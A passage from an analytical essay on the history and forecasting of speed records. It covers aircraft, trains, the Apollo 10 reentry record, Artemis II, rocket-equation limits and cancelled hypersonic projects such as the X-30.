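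A random walk fitted to the five records up to 1961 gives a central forecast of about 640,000 km/h for 2026. This is higher than the fitted exponential's 58,000 km/h because the random walk starts from the latest record, which lies above the exponential's trend line. The 90% band runs from about 700 km/h, which is impossible because a record can't fall, to 600 million km/h, more than half the speed of light. The band is so wide because the model treats the leap between 1947 and 1961 as an enormous shock and allows for more shocks of that size in either direction.

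This calculation gives about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be no higher than it actually is, so a plateau would not have been a great surprise, though the model could not represent a permanent stop. The model would also have given no warning in 1969, because the record had grown since 1961 at close to its average rate since 1829.

Pierre Gonod (1990), in *Technological Forecasting*, a paper for the UN's industrial development agency, considered long-range error bands practically useless because they become so wide. This band was too wide to design an airliner around, but it would have been very useful for showing how uncertain a forecast of near-infinite speeds by 1982 was.

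The random walk is an assumption that doesn't suit every technology. Howell and colleagues tested it on the working lifespans of spacecraft sent to other worlds since 1959 and concluded that it did not fit. One of their statistical tests rejected it only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.047, but the pattern of year-to-year changes also didn't look like a random walk. Ordinary regression had done no better on the same data, predicting lifespans longer than the history of spaceflight.

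### Bad data and missing variables

Some of the faults in the speed forecasts came from careless use of the method. Stine covered 32,000 years with little more than a dozen points, several of them wrong. The charts also mixed vehicles that did different jobs. Hetman's interstellar chart, for example, put missiles and satellites on the same line as cars. Trains and airliners both carry passengers between cities, but none of the vehicles that raised the overall speed record from 1947 onwards could do that.

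A chart of record holders also leaves out intended successors that failed. The United States spent about fifteen years and around a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft before cancelling it in 1961. It never flew, so it doesn't appear on any speed chart, and such charts make it look as though the next technology always arrived.

More careful forecasters could have corrected these faults, but the method has a deeper problem, which is that its only variables are performance and time. Gonod argued that anyone drawing an envelope curve should consider three kinds of constraint. Absolute constraints come from the laws of nature or the human body, relative ones from the current state of a particular technology, and economic ones from what users need and will pay for. He thought the details collected along the way might be worth more than the curve. This seems right for speed, since a forecaster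 who looked into fuel costs or the value of a saved hour would have learned things that past speed records could not show.

Envelope curves also lacked an account of where successor technologies come from. Ayres (1987) offered one in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, nearly two decades after his defence of envelope curves. He described progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. A breakthrough opens up new possibilities, and returns to research are high at first, then decline as engineers use up the best ideas and approach the next barrier. One of his examples was the speed of sound. The power an aircraft needs rises steeply near Mach 1, whereas people had expected speed to increase roughly in step with engine power.

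Progress can become much more expensive as a technology approaches a barrier, as it did in oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, introduced in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the amount of petrol from a barrel. The next three major processes each improved performance by 22% to 35%, but cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to develop. A chart of performance alone would not show these rising costs.

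Ayres's model explains why an S-curve flattens, but the envelope keeps rising only if another breakthrough comes. He thought the exact timing of breakthroughs was very hard to predict. Barriers are also hard to judge. He cited computer chess as a problem whose difficulty people had underestimated, and wrote that progress had slowed and nobody was still predicting when machines would catch up with the best human players. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

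## Did record and military speeds foretell the speeds passengers would get?

Up to the Boeing 707, airliners tended to cruise at speeds that fighters had reached some years before. Ralph Lenz, the Air Force planner, saw that fighter speeds could be used to forecast airliner speeds. Forecasters call this a precursor forecast. Lenz compared the speeds of combat and transport aircraft in his 1962 report, three years after writing his MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*.

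### How the precursor method works

The method requires two series, one of which regularly reaches each level before the other. The forecaster measures the delay and shifts the leading curve to the right by that amount. If combat aircraft fly at speed c(t) in year t and airliners follow L years later, the forecast for airliners is a(t) = c(t − L). The forecaster doesn't have to extrapolate speeds for the next L years, because combat aircraft have already reached them.

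Unlike envelope curves, the method also had a mechanism behind it, because airliners drew on technology developed for the military. The DoD-NASA-DOT study of 1972 counted 51 major advances in American aviation since 1925 and credited the military with sponsoring about 70% of them. Manufacturers had used what they learned from the military's swept-wing jets to build the first American jet airliners. *Net Technical Assessment* (Hawxhurst, 1974), a report on methods for the US Defense Department, reprinted a version of the speed chart and said that military capabilities often spread into commercial markets.

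The table pairs four airliners with fighters whose top speed was close to the airliner's cruising speed.

| Airliner | Cruising speed (km/h) | Entered service | Fighter of similar top speed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 333 | 1936 | Hawker Fury, 1931 | 5 years |
| Lockheed Constellation | about 500 | early 1946 | Hawker Hurricane, late 1937 | 8 years |
| Boeing 707 | about 900 | 1958 | Lockheed P-80, 1945 | 13 years |
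| Concorde | about 2,150 | 1976 | Lockheed F-104, 1958 | 18 years |

The lag more than tripled in forty years, though not smoothly. The DC-7C, one of the fastest piston-engined airliners, entered service in 1956 and cruised at about 570 km/h. The Spitfire had reached that speed in 1938, so the lag had grown to 18 years before the 707 cut it to 13. According to DoD-NASA-DOT, the lag grew because extra speed became steadily harder and more expensive for transport aircraft to achieve, and was less valuable for them than for combat aircraft.

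Fighters reached Mach 2 in service in 1958, and the SR-71 followed at Mach 3 in 1966. A forecaster who used the 707's lag of 13 years would have expected Mach 2 airliners in 1971 and Mach 3 airliners in 1979. Concorde arrived in 1976, five years later than that forecast, and the Mach 3 airliner never came. Most passengers never flew at Mach 2, and most airlines stopped following military speeds just below the speed of sound. When DoD-NASA-DOT updated Lenz's chart in March 1972, it added a separate line for subsonic transports, which by then included the Boeing 747. According to DoD-NASA-DOT, the 747 cruised at about 580 mph (930 km/h), a speed that fighters had passed in the 1940s.

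Airlines went on adopting military technology after that. The Air Force had paid for large high-bypass turbofans for the C-5, a freight aircraft. These engines produced about twice the thrust of older jets of similar weight, burned less fuel per unit of thrust and made less noise. Pratt & Whitney lost the competition to power the C-5, but its design became the basis for the 747's engine. The fuel economy of military freighters would have been a better guide to the airliners of the 1970s than the speed of fighters.

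Slower adoption in general doesn't seem to explain the growing lag in speed either. The average delay between the first demonstration of an advance and its first civil use fell from 8.1 years for advances of the 1940s to 5.4 years for those of the 1950s. Part of the fall came about because many of the later advances were in electronics and support systems, which are less risky to adopt than a new wing or engine. Swept wings, for example, took nine years to reach airlines. Still, the figures suggest that airlines could get the technology for higher speeds sooner than they were willing to pay for it.

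### Why combat aircraft stopped getting faster

A precursor forecast also fails if the leading series stops rising, as this one did in the 1960s. The table leaves out pure research aircraft such as the X-15, which no air force used in operations, but includes the XB-70 because it began as a bomber.

| Aircraft | Role | Entered service | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-104 | Fighter | 1958 | Mach 2 |
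| B-58 | Bomber | 1960 | Mach 2 |
| XB-70 | Experimental bomber | Never; first flew in 1964 | Mach 3.1 |
| SR-71 | Reconnaissance | 1966 | Mach 3.3 |
| MiG-25 | Interceptor | 1970 | Mach 2.8 |
| F-15 | Fighter | 1976 | Mach 2.5 |
| F-22 | Fighter | 2005 | About Mach 2 |
| F-35 | Fighter | 2015 | Mach 1.6 |

The next American fighter, the F-47, will not change the pattern much. *Next-Gen Combat Planes* (Geer, 2025) gives a scheduled first flight in 2028 and an expected top speed of Mach 2 or more, which would make it about as fast as the F-104.

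American planners had counted on height and speed to get bombers past Soviet defences. The U-2 spy plane was slow, but it flew above 20 km, where its operators hoped nothing could reach it. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet surface-to-air missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The US Air Force increasingly trained its bomber crews to fly low instead, where the curve of the Earth and the terrain hid them from radar. Air near the ground is about four times as dense as at 12 km, so an aircraft flying at the same speed meets roughly four times the drag. The B-58 had to stay below Mach 1 at low level, and the B-70, the Mach 3 bomber the Air Force wanted next, would have had to as well.

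Ballistic missiles weakened the case further. A missile covers 10,000 km in about half an hour, while a bomber at Mach 3 needs more than three hours. In March 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that missiles made a full B-70 programme unnecessary and economically unjustifiable, and the Air Force ended up with two research aircraft. The heavy bombers that later entered American service were slower than the B-58. The B-1B reaches about Mach 1.25, and the B-2 is subsonic. The military still bought fast vehicles, but increasingly these were missiles, which carry no crew and gave airliner designers little to copy.

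Speed could still protect an aircraft. No enemy ever shot down an SR-71, although several tried. But the SR-71 needed special fuel, frequent mid-air refuelling and an expensive airframe. The Air Force could justify these for a few dozen reconnaissance aircraft but not for a whole bomber force.

Much of the expense of flying faster came from heat. When an aircraft brings the air in front of it to rest, the air's temperature rises to T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the outside temperature in kelvin and M is the Mach number. At 12 km, where the outside temperature is about −57°C, the air reaches −25°C at Mach 0.85, 117°C at Mach 2 and 334°C at Mach 3. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose much of their strength well below 334°C. Lockheed therefore built the SR-71 mostly of titanium, which was expensive and difficult to work, and the designers of the MiG-25 used mainly steel, which was heavy.

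Fighter designers also tried for Mach 3. Naval Gazing (2026), a military blog, explains that many programmes began, but the thrust and fuel required rose too steeply, making the aircraft huge and expensive. The MiG-25, the only one of these fighters to enter service in large numbers, weighed over 36 tonnes. It carried about 16 tonnes of fuel internally and another 4.5 tonnes in external tanks. A fully loaded early F-16 weighed less than that fuel.

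**Air combat.** Fighter pilots seldom used the speed they already had. Over Vietnam, American crews flew aircraft capable of Mach 2 but fought mostly below or around Mach 1. They usually had to identify a target by eye before firing, their early missiles often missed, and many fights turned into contests of turning. The radius of a level turn is

R = v²/(g√(n² − 1)),

where v is speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the lift in multiples of the aircraft's weight. At n = 6 and a height of 5 km, the radius is about 1.1 km at Mach 0.8 and 7 km at Mach 2. A pilot who kept up Mach 2 would soon have lost sight of an opponent who was turning. SlashGear's *Why Do Modern Fighter Jets Have Lower Top Speeds?* claims that in the Gulf War of 1991 no American aircraft exceeded Mach 1.03 in any engagement.

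The designers of the F-15 still gave it a top speed of Mach 2.5, partly because of the MiG-25, but they gave higher priority to turning, climbing and radar. Stealth then made high speed harder to achieve. According to another post on Naval Gazing (2026), the newest fighters are slightly slower than their predecessors because their air inlets have to hide the engine's fan blades from radar and so can't be shaped purely for airflow. Stealth also relied on computers, which were improving much faster than jet engines. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* describes how engineers needed them to calculate a design's radar reflections, and then to keep the resulting aircraft stable in flight.

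The Air Force still wanted speed. NDU Press (2019) lists supersonic flight without afterburners among the priorities for the F-22, along with stealth, integrated electronics and manoeuvrability. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could hold a moderate supersonic speed, which is more useful in combat than a short dash at Mach 2.5 but looks like a step backwards on a chart of top speeds. Budget pressure also discouraged higher top speeds. A NATO review of the decades after the Second World War found that cost had steadily become more important relative to performance.

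### Forecasting fighters after the goal had changed

Top speed was a poor summary of what air forces wanted from fighters, so a forecaster might do better with several characteristics. In 1993 Joseph Martino, a retired Air Force officer who wrote textbooks on forecasting, tried this with 26 American jet fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1982. His regression estimated when an aircraft should have first flown from its specifications. Out of 17 characteristics, he used maximum Mach number, mean flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of the aircraft's beyond-visual-range missiles.

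Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), in *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, asked how well this would have worked in 1960. They refitted the regression to the 19 fighters that had flown by then:

year = 1937.4 + 6.89M + 4.03F + 0.0027P + 0.34R,

where M is the Mach number, F the hours between failures, P the payload in pounds and R the missile range in miles. Each additional Mach number counts as 6.9 years of progress. If the other three characteristics had stayed the same after 1960, fighters would have needed to gain Mach 3.2 by 1982 to keep up, which would have taken them past Mach 5.

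In Martino's full set of aircraft, a Mach number counts as only 5.4 years. This is lower than the earlier estimate, as one would expect if later designers cared less about speed, but the earlier estimate has a standard error of 1.8 years, so the difference could be chance.

Inman and colleagues then gave the regression model the specifications of seven later fighters and compared its predictions with those of a second method. This method builds a frontier from the best earlier aircraft, judged on all four characteristics together, and estimates how fast it advances. *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982* (2006) revised the second method's results a year later, and the new figures imply an advance of about 7% a year. The F-15's specifications, for example, were 3.3 times as good as the 1959 frontier. An improvement of that size takes about 18 years at 7% a year.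 The older aircraft used for the comparison dated from 1956 on average, so the predicted first flight was in 1974, two years after the actual one.

| Fighter | First flight | Regression | Frontier, 2005 version | Frontier, 2006 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959 | 1961 | 1964 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1963 | 1968 | 1977 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976 | 1979 | 1978 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1968 | 1972 | 1974 |
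| F-16 | 1974 | 1968 | 1973 | 1972 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1972 | 1973 | 1976 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1975 | 1974 | 1978 |
| Average error | | 6.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.7 years |

The regression predicted six of the seven fighters too early. Measured by these four characteristics, fighters improved more slowly after 1960 than before. Part of the error for the F-4E arises because it is a later version of an aircraft that first flew in 1958, so a prediction of 1959 is quite good for the basic design. The F-5E came earlier than predicted because its designers had accepted a very short range, and the model did not include range.

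The frontier method did better, but seven aircraft make a weak test. In the 2005 version, the difference in average error had a p-value of 7%. The 2006 version has 0.85% in its results table but still 7% in the text. For the F-14 and the F-5E, the method also has several equally good solutions, which can give different dates.

A more serious problem is that both methods relied partly on hindsight. Martino chose his four characteristics using data up to 1982, and the specifications of the seven fighters also came from after 1960. A forecaster in 1960 would have had to guess that reliability and missile range would become so important, and that top speed would stop rising. Martino also tried a scoring model, in which experts decide how much each characteristic matters. Inman and colleagues left it out of their test because any expert they could ask already knew what had happened.

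None of these models included stealth. Based on speed alone, the pre-1960 equation gives the F-35 a date nearly three years earlier than the F-104's. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Technological change in U.S. jet fighter aircraft*, used prices to estimate which characteristics the US government valued most. Stealth came first, followed by advanced electronics. The price of a fighter rose by 12.6% a year from 1944 onwards, but by only 2.6% after adjusting for quality, so they conclude that the technology improved by about 10% a year. That is probably too high, because part of the price increase may reflect small production runs and weak competition instead of better aircraft. Even so, the sensors on modern fighters make it hard to conclude that progress ended when top speeds stopped rising.

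In a companion paper, *Measuring technological trends* (2014), Bongers and Torres estimated that the F-22 put American fighters about 20 years ahead of Russian ones. But the F-22 has a lower top speed than the MiG-25, which entered service 35 years earlier.

### Records and service speeds on land

Trains and cars can also go faster than people normally travel in them. A record can be set at any price, but a regular service has to run at a speed someone will keep paying for. The same distinction matters for AI systems that set records with more computing than customers would buy.

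| Vehicles | Record (km/h) | Service speed (km/h) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled trains | 574.8 (2007) | 350, fast Chinese trains | 1.6 |
| Magnetic-levitation trains | 603 (2015) | 431, Shanghai airport line until 2021 | 1.4 |
| Magnetic-levitation trains | 603 (2015) | 300, the same line after the 2021 cut | 2.0 |
| Cars | 1,228 (1997) | 130, a common motorway limit | 9.4 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,530 (1976) | 900, airliners | 3.9 |
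| All crewed vehicles | 39,938 (1969) | 900, airliners | 44 |

Record speeds are closer to service speeds where the record vehicle resembles the ones in service. The TGV that set the 2007 record was a shortened train with larger wheels and more power, but it ran on a new line built for ordinary passenger trains. Even so, air resistance at the record speed of 575 km/h is about 2.7 times that at 350 km/h, and wear, noise and stopping distances also increase.

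The record car, ThrustSSC, had almost nothing in common with an ordinary one. It used two jet engines from a fighter, burned about 18 litres of fuel a second (more than 5,000 litres per 100 km) and needed a dry lake bed in Nevada to run on. Engineers can learn a lot from its record about jet engines and supersonic airflow near the ground, but they can't use it to predict how fast people will drive to work.

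Rail provides the strongest support for using records to predict passenger speeds, although the lag is extremely long. The German electric railcar reached 210 km/h in 1903, and Japan's first Shinkansen line carried passengers at that speed in 1964, 61 years later. The French record of 331 km/h dates from 1955, and Chinese trains exceeded it in regular service in 2008, after 53 years. In both cases, somebody first had to pay for an entirely new railway with gentle curves and no level crossings. A similar lag would put passengers on 575 km/h wheeled trains in the 2060s, but two cases are very little evidence for that prediction.

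## Why has nobody travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10?

The crew of Apollo 10 set their speed record while falling towards the Earth, without using an engine. Any capsule that falls from the Moon reaches almost the same speed. By contrast, people usually break train and car records by building a more powerful machine.

### The record and the near miss

The record has two published figures. The capsule's peak speed was 24,816 mph (39,938 km/h). The other figure, 24,791 mph (39,897 km/h), is harder to explain. NASA's *Apollo 10 Clears the Way for the first Moon Landing* gives it as the speed at entry interface, the height of 122 km that engineers treat as the top of the atmosphere, but Szelc's figure for that height converts to 24,760 mph. Guinness World Records now gives 24,816 mph, but it seems to have given 24,791 mph in its 2016 edition, according to QuizzClub's *Who holds the record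 for traveling the highest speed*.

Artemis II took its crew a record 406,771 km from Earth, and NASA officials put their maximum speed on the way back at 24,664 mph (39,693 km/h). NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* reports this speed but has 48,021 km/h in its headline, which would have broken the speed record by 20%. The headline figure matches the Mach 38.89 on pilot Victor Glover's display multiplied by the speed of sound at sea level. Sound travels at only about 274 metres per second in the very cold air about 90 km up, and using that speed instead gives roughly 38,370 km/h.

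Channels TV's *Artemis II nears Pacific splashdown finale* (2026) gives the same projected entry speed. Dunn's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) gives one about 1,300 km/h higher, close to NASA's final figure. The Earth's rotation would explain a gap of about that size, so the lower speed is almost certainly relative to the air and the higher one inertial, like Apollo 10's record.

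*Project Apollo Statistical Tables* (Orloff, 2024) lists the speeds at entry interface for all nine Apollo returns from the Moon. Apollo 8, 10, 11, 13 and 16 were above 39,693 km/h. These five flights carried thirteen different people, so collectSPACE's claim that only three people have gone faster than the Artemis II crew looks wrong. The fastest and slowest of the nine returns differed by less than 250 km/h.

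### Falling from the Moon

If we ignore the Moon's own gravity, a spacecraft that coasts from distance d to distance r from the Earth's centre arrives at a speed v given by

v² = 2GM(1/r − 1/d) + u²,

where u is its speed at the start and GM, which sets the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². A capsule that starts from rest at the Moon's distance reaches entry interface at about 39,540 km/h. One that starts from rest infinitely far away gets there at about 39,880 km/h, which is the escape velocity at that height. The Moon is already so far away that falling from any greater distance adds at most 340 km/h. Artemis II went about 7,600 km farther out than Apollo 10, and this was worth about 6 km/h.

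A spacecraft returning from the Moon gains most of its speed near the end of the trip. According to the Apollo Flight Journal, Apollo 10 was travelling at about 11,750 km/h when it was 67,000 km from Earth. It more than tripled that speed in the remaining four hours and 38 minutes.

Escape velocity is √2 times the speed of a circular orbit at the same height, or 41% higher. This explains why the record rose by 42% between Gagarin's flight and Apollo 10. Orbital speed and escape velocity are the two natural speeds for a craft near the Earth, and crews went from the first to very nearly the second in eight years.

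Apollo 10 was slightly faster than the other flights because its crew took a quicker route home. The table uses Orloff's data for the first four flights that orbited the Moon.

| Flight | Speed change from the burn for home (m/s) | Hours from burn to entry interface | Speed at entry interface (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 10 | 1,122 | 54.2 | 39,847 |
| Apollo 8 | 1,073 | 57.4 | 39,745 |
| Apollo 11 | 999 | 59.6 | 39,715 |
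| Apollo 12 | 927 | 71.9 | 39,630 |

Apollo 10's burn changed its speed by 195 m/s (700 km/h) more than Apollo 12's. This saved almost 18 hours but added only 217 km/h to its arrival speed. A higher starting speed adds little because the formula adds the squares of the speeds. A capsule already moving at 3,600 km/h at the Moon's distance reaches Earth only about 160 km/h faster than one that starts from rest.

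A capsule's path through the atmosphere has little effect on how fast it is going when it arrives, and NASA (2026) reports that Artemis II's entry speed was within 1 mph of predictions. This casts doubt on Felton's claim that Artemis II had been expected to break the record at 40,000 km/h (25,000 mph), and missed it because NASA chose a more gradual entry to protect the heat shield. The 25,000 mph figure was probably rounded.

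### What would break the record?

The way to break the record with the least fuel would be to fire the engine shortly before entry, when nearly all of the added speed would go into the spacecraft's top speed. Artemis II would have needed to add about 70 m/s, or 7% of the change in speed Apollo 11 used to leave lunar orbit. But the extra speed would have got the crew home only minutes earlier and put more heat into the heat shield, and a shield of the same design had cracked on an uncrewed flight in 2022.

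A crew returning from Mars would probably break the record even on the most economical route. Their ship would already be moving relative to the Earth before the Earth's gravity had much effect on it. If w is that initial speed, the entry speed is √(escape velocity² + w²). On the most economical route, w is about 2.9 km/s, which gives an entry speed of about 41,300 km/h. Mars is always at least 140 times as far away as the Moon, yet this return would be only 3% faster than Apollo 10's. A faster route that doubled w would give about 45,200 km/h, or 13% above the record.

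The route that uses the least propellant takes about eight and a half months each way, and the crew would have to wait at Mars for more than a year until the planets lined up again. On the faster route, each kilogram of the capsule would have to lose nearly 30% more energy in the atmosphere than Apollo 10's did. The crew could use their engines to slow down first, but that would take a lot of propellant, and they might not set a record.

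The uncrewed Stardust capsule survived such an entry in 2006, when it brought back comet dust at about 46,400 km/h. Until then, Apollo 10's entry had been the fastest by any spacecraft, according to daviddarling.info's *Apollo 10*. Stardust decelerated at up to 34 g, about five times the peak for Apollo 10's crew, so a crewed capsule would have to use lift to brake more gradually.

### The rocket equation

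Going much faster than a falling capsule takes propellant. The rocket equation gives the amount:

m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ),

where m₀ is the mass of the spacecraft before the burn, m₁ the mass after it, Δv the change in speed and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. The mass ratio grows exponentially because the engine must also accelerate the propellant that it has not yet burned.

In Orloff's figures for Apollo 11, for example, the spacecraft weighed 16.77 tonnes before the burn that took it out of lunar orbit and 12.15 tonnes afterwards, and its speed changed by 999 m/s. The mass ratio is 1.38, so the exhaust speed was 999/ln 1.38, or about 3,100 m/s. The table shows how much propellant the same engine would need to give the same final mass a larger change in speed.

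| Change in speed (km/s) | Propellant (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 8 | 147 |

Doubling the change in speed squares the mass ratio. The real amounts would be higher because the larger tanks would add mass.

At the 1947–1969 rate of growth, the speed record would have doubled again by about 1973. To double it with a burn just before entry, this spacecraft would have needed about 420 tonnes of propellant. Apollo 11's spacecraft, including the lander, weighed 44 tonnes on its way to the Moon. The Saturn V that launched it weighed over 2,900 tonnes, and the only part that came back weighed less than five tonnes.

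A faster exhaust reduces the amount of propellant needed. In the 1960s, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission ground-tested nuclear rocket engines that heated hydrogen in a reactor and expelled it at around 8 km/s. With such an engine, the 8 km/s speed change in the last row would take about 20 tonnes of propellant instead of 147, though the reactor and the bulky hydrogen tanks would add weight. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it had no missions left for the engines.

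### Why crews stayed in low Earth orbit

NASA built Apollo to meet President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Speed was a by-product. Once Apollo 11 had met the goal, there was much less reason to pay for more flights.

Apollo's funding was already falling when Apollo 10 set the speed record in 1969. Orloff's budget table shows it peaking at $2.97 billion in 1966, then dropping to $2.03 billion in 1969, $0.60 billion in 1972 and $0.08 billion in 1973. In August 1968, before anyone had flown on a Saturn V, NASA decided to build no more than the fifteen it had already ordered. A forecaster who followed the budget could have seen that trips to the Moon would soon end, even while the speed curve was still rising.

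NASA had planned ten landings, up to Apollo 20. It cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 to use its rocket to launch the Skylab space station, and cancelled two more landings that September. Some of the leftover Saturn V hardware went on public display.

In September 1969 a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, and a crewed landing on Mars as early as the 1980s. President Nixon didn't want another programme on Apollo's scale, and in January 1972 he approved only the Space Shuttle, which could not leave low Earth orbit. The Soviet Union could not send crews to the Moon either, because its Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972.

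Both countries then sent their crews to orbit, mostly to space stations. The Soviet Union launched the first, Salyut 1, in 1971. Skylab followed in 1973, Mir in 1986 and the International Space Station in 1998, and China began building its own in 2021. A station's speed depends only on its orbit, and is about 27,600 km/h at a height of 400 km. A crew must match that speed to dock, however good their rocket is. Astronauts in higher orbits move more slowly.

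### Uncrewed spacecraft kept getting faster

The German-American probe Helios 2 reached about 253,000 km/h relative to the Sun in 1976, according to Zinio Unlimited. Felton gives 635,266 km/h for the Parker Solar Probe in 2023, and that probe reached 692,000 km/h in December 2024. The record for probes therefore rose 2.7-fold in 48 years, a doubling time of about 33 years. It has kept rising, but far more slowly than human speed did before 1969.

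Parker also gets its speed from falling. It used repeated flybys of Venus to lower its orbit, and at its closest approach to the Sun it moves at about 98% of the Sun's escape velocity at that distance. Its record shows that engineers can now protect a probe very close to the Sun, but gives little evidence about whether they could have built a faster ship for people.

New Horizons, the probe that NASA launched towards Pluto in 2006, is a fairer comparison, because its launch speed was measured relative to the Earth. It left at about 58,500 km/h, nearly 50% faster than Apollo 10. But it weighed less than half a tonne, about a hundredth as much as the Apollo spacecraft with its lander. Most of the extra speed was possible because the probe was so light and did not have to return.

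People could have gone somewhat faster than Apollo 10's record of 39,938 km/h with the rockets of 1969, and much faster with bigger or nuclear ones. But physics made the next steps small or very expensive. Even a ship leaving the solar system needs only about 60,000 km/h when it sets out from near the Earth, and no nearby destination requires more. A lavishly funded space programme would probably have broken the record by 3% to 13% on the way back from Mars, but could not have kept up the doubling of the 1950s and 1960s for long.

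### Flights now planned

The next Artemis crew won't come close to the record, because they will stay in Earth orbit and should return at around 28,000 km/h. In an update on 23 October 2026, NASA scheduled this 14-day flight, Artemis III, for 2027. The crew will practise docking with test versions of lunar landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Artemis IV is due to land on the Moon in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that China plans a landing of its own by 2030.

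Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (10 November 2026) gives the same dates. In it, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, says he currently cares less about whether the landers are ready than about launching large rockets at least once a year. NASA's October update mentions a first crewed mission to Mars but gives no date.

Crews returning from the Moon will probably reach Earth at between 39,600 and 39,850 km/h, as the Apollo crews did. One could beat Apollo 10 by a few kilometres per hour if it took a slightly quicker route home.

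## Why did hypersonic aircraft and spaceplanes not continue the curve?

People travel at speeds between the SR-71's 3,530 km/h and the 28,000 km/h of orbit only briefly, on the way to or from orbit. From the 1950s onwards, engineers tried to fill this gap with winged aircraft. None of these would have beaten Apollo 10's record, but a reusable aircraft flying at Mach 5 or Mach 25 would have let air forces, and perhaps passengers, fly faster.

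### From the X-15 to the hypersonic airliner

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA, the Air Force and the Navy used to study flight above Mach 5. A B-52 bomber carried it to an altitude of about 14 km and released it. The rocket engine ran for a minute or two, and the pilot glided down to a dry lake bed. Three aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, at a total cost of about $300 million. On 3 October 1967 William Knight reached Mach 6.7, or 7,274 km/h. Orbital speed is nearly four times as fast and takes almost fifteen times as much energy per kilogram.

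Knight's aircraft carried a dummy ramjet under its tail, shaped like an engine that NASA hoped to test later. Shock waves from the dummy struck the fin that held it, and the heat burned holes through the metal. The dummy fell off, and that aircraft never flew again. Six weeks after Knight's flight, another X-15 broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The programme ended in October 1968, with most of its research done.

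Overt Defense's *Stratolaunch Completes First Flight of a Reusable Hypersonic Aircraft Since 1968* (2025) explains that the X-15's crewed speed record still stands largely because nobody needed such speed again. The record covers only powered aircraft, and Space Shuttle crews flew at up to Mach 25 while gliding back to Earth through the upper atmosphere.

The Air Force had wanted to fly that fast much earlier. Dyna-Soar, which it began in 1957, was a one-man glider that would ride into space on a Titan rocket and land on a runway. Possible missions included reconnaissance, bombing and inspecting other countries' satellites. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it in December 1963, after the Air Force had spent about $400 million but before Boeing had finished the first glider. He saw no military job that clearly required it, and on the same day he announced a small space station whose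 crews would travel in ordinary capsules.

Other designers hoped to take off from a runway and use the oxygen in the air for most of the climb. A hydrogen-fuelled rocket has to carry its own oxygen, which makes up more than four-fifths of the propellant's weight. In an Air Force study called Aerospaceplane, companies proposed using very cold liquid hydrogen to liquefy incoming air, which a rocket engine could then burn with the hydrogen. *Facing the Heat Barrier*, a NASA history of hypersonics, describes a variant Lockheed preferred, which chilled the air without liquefying it. This needed less hydrogen for cooling, and Lockheed expected 300,000 pounds of thrust from it. The Air Force gave up the study in 1963 without building an aircraft.

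NASA and the aircraft companies also studied hypersonic airliners through the 1960s and 1970s, mostly hydrogen-fuelled designs for about Mach 6. The work was cheap compared with the other projects and produced drawings, wind-tunnel models and some structural tests. No airline or government offered to pay for an aircraft. In 1977 NASA also dropped a planned research aircraft to follow the X-15, after its estimated cost reached about $200 million.

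A Mach 6 airliner would have saved less time than its speed suggests. If it sped up and slowed down at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, which is comfortable for passengers, it would need half an hour and 1,600 km to reach Mach 6, and the same again to stop. A 6,000 km flight would take nearly an hour and a half, compared with three hours at Mach 2, and the aircraft would be at full speed for less than half the distance.

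### The National Aerospace Plane

A week after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, President Reagan announced "a new Orient Express" that could go into orbit or fly from Washington to Tokyo within two hours, according to *Airpork*, Gray's critical article on the project. These goals require very different speeds, an average of about 5,500 km/h (roughly Mach 5) for the flight to Tokyo and about Mach 25 for orbit.

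The government planned an experimental aircraft, the X-30, with a crew of two. It was supposed to take off from a runway, reach orbit without dropping any stages, and land on a runway. A secret $5.5 million study had concluded in 1985 that this was feasible. The General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, was fairly hopeful at first. Its report *National Aero-Space Plane* (1988) called flight tests by the end of 1994 "probably feasible but ambitious".

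GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992) reported that the program's estimated cost had risen from $3.1 billion to as much as $17 billion. Inflation accounted for only a small part of the increase. The contractors also expected to miss 21 of their 38 technical milestones by September 1993, when officials were due to decide whether to build the aircraft.

Weight was one of the X-30's main problems. In 1988 and 1989 military users asked for payload capacity and other features of an operational aircraft, which made the design larger, heavier and less likely to reach orbit. The National Space Council removed these features in July 1989, but the design was still too heavy. The contractors had a take-off limit of 193 tonnes, and in 1991 they kept the size and weight fixed by reducing the fuel, which left too little to reach orbit. Program officials estimated that an aircraft with enough fuel would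 weigh at least 250 tonnes. Redesigns in 1992 lowered the estimate to between 145 and 222 tonnes, a range so wide that nobody could tell whether the X-30 would work.

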